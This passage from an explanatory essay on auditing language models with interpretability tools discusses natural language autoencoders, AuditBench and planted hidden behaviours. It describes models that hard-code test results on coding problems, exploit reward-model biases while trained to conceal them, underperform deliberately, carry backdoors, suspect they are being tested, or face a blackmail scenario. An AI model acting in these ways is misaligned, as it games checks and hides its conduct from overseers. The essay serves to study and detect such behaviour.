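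Steering towards honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered targets often produced confessions to faults they didn't have. A false lead does little harm if the investigator can check it with one question, but every check uses part of a limited budget.

The third difficulty is forming the right hypothesis, even when investigators have evidence for it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Investigators then asked the target general questions about puzzles and coding, but never gave it an impossible programming problem.

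Another target becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users to please them. The summaries were accurate and would have seemed like strong evidence to anyone who knew the answer, but an investigator who didn't know it had to choose between two explanations of the same enthusiasm. Investigators could have tested these explanations with a long conversation about something dull, in which the user expressed no opinions and showed no work. If the target's enthusiasm still kept rising, it would be hard to explain as sycophancy.

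This is a problem for any score given by a judge who knows the truth. Recognising that a description fits a known behaviour is much easier than inferring the behaviour from the description. The lending auditor might likewise read that a model responds to "regional repayment patterns" and conclude that it tracks the local economy, while someone who already knew about the postcode penalty would count the same phrase as a good clue.

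### An audit with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a better result for an interpretability tool on the Haiku model from the original exercise. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about that exercise. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, could also search the training data, use a sparse autoencoder or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). To win, it had to establish in its report that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just that the target had those habits.

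In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. If runs were independent, ten runs with a 13% success rate would have a 75% chance of producing at least one win, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate. The auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports were right.

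In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for something like a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and applied the NLA to that reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions identified the habit as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate with the other habits. Its labels were accurate but too specific to answer the question. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits that auditors found, so they mainly helped auditors identify the common cause.

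The interpretability tools also helped auditors who could search all the training data. But the tools made no difference when auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented Oxford documents. These auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than auditors with all the data, who mostly searched the later stages because they expected the problem to have started there.

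The success rate depends on which layer the NLA reads, and a real auditor might choose the wrong one. The study used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located the idea of reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Trying several layers would take a lot of compute, because each needs its own NLA. Training one for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

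The NLA may also have contained the answer before it was given any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it only on general text, but they started from a copy of the target, which had been trained on the Oxford documents. Some of its descriptions named the Oxford study even when the prompts were general. They interpret this as the NLA's training drawing out information that was already in the target. That information is still useful to an auditor because it came from the model under investigation, whereas the verbalizers' stereotyped guesses about invented people came from general knowledge. But the descriptions are weaker evidence that the idea was present in the particular activation described, or that it caused the target to add chocolate.

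### Planted and natural behaviour

Researchers have to plant a behaviour in a model to know what an auditor should find, and planting it can make it unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training might not cause such a change.

Their results vary greatly with how the targets were trained. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained targets with milder concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained targets with stronger concealment training. On the second group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

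Assisted text completion worked much better on targets trained on documents than on those trained on conversations. It found the behaviour in 87% of runs on document-trained targets with milder concealment training and 83% with stronger. Since its overall rate was 58%, it must have averaged about 31% on the conversation-trained targets. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own hidden behaviour can evidently be led to write something similar. The Haiku model was trained on such documents too, so it is the kind of target on which tools tend to look best. A lender's model that learned from past loan decisions to penalise postcodes would not have been trained on documents about doing so, so the NLA's success is only weak evidence that a similar tool would find the penalty.

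In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural faults, because most natural faults don't come with special training against confession, and some appear often in ordinary use. But questioning might not reveal every natural fault. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise from 2025 in which investigators had to find models that deliberately underperformed, and access to inputs and outputs was not enough. So although assisted prompting outperformed interpretability tools in AuditBench, it may not do so for every kind of fault.

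AuditBench also can't measure how often a tool leads to false alarms. All 56 targets had a hidden behaviour, and investigators were not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. An auditor who must approve or suspend a model needs to know how often investigators would report the same fault in a model that doesn't have it. Testing targets with nothing planted in them would help, but imperfectly, because the original Llama model has quirks that an investigator could correctly report without getting credit.

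Real audits provide some evidence about natural faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user was a native speaker of that language. In all five conversations the researchers studied, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

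The researchers confirmed their suspicion by checking the training data, so the finding doesn't rest on the NLA's descriptions alone. But no other team investigated the same fault without an NLA, and an engineer who saw a model answer English questions in Russian might well have checked the training data anyway. The case shows that the tool can contribute to a successful audit of a natural fault, but it doesn't show how much time the tool saved or how often it would mislead.

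When nobody can know the true answer, researchers can check whether a tool's reports change as they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested, a suspicion that could make it behave better than usual. According to Anthropic, NLA descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had allowed training on their data. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven tests they tried.

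These results support using the reports to compare one test with another, but they don't show that the 26% is accurate. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply. An auditor who samples so few tokens could easily miss a brief but important thought.

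Newer work uses simpler components to look for hidden behaviours. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They report that neurons help an auditor find planted behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger. The method needs no extra training, but it does need the original model, which a developer usually has but an outside auditor may not.

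### What Anthropic trusts the tools to do

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. It describes the auditing test on the Haiku model as a toy case, and it tries to use independent methods to confirm what the descriptions suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, rather than on a complete account of how neural networks work. The team's tasks include investigating why models misbehave and monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words.

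One reason is that overseers may learn less from reading a model's output in the future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, overseers will know less without an explanation, and an accurate description of activations could become informative even if it would be redundant today.

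Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models already rely on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.
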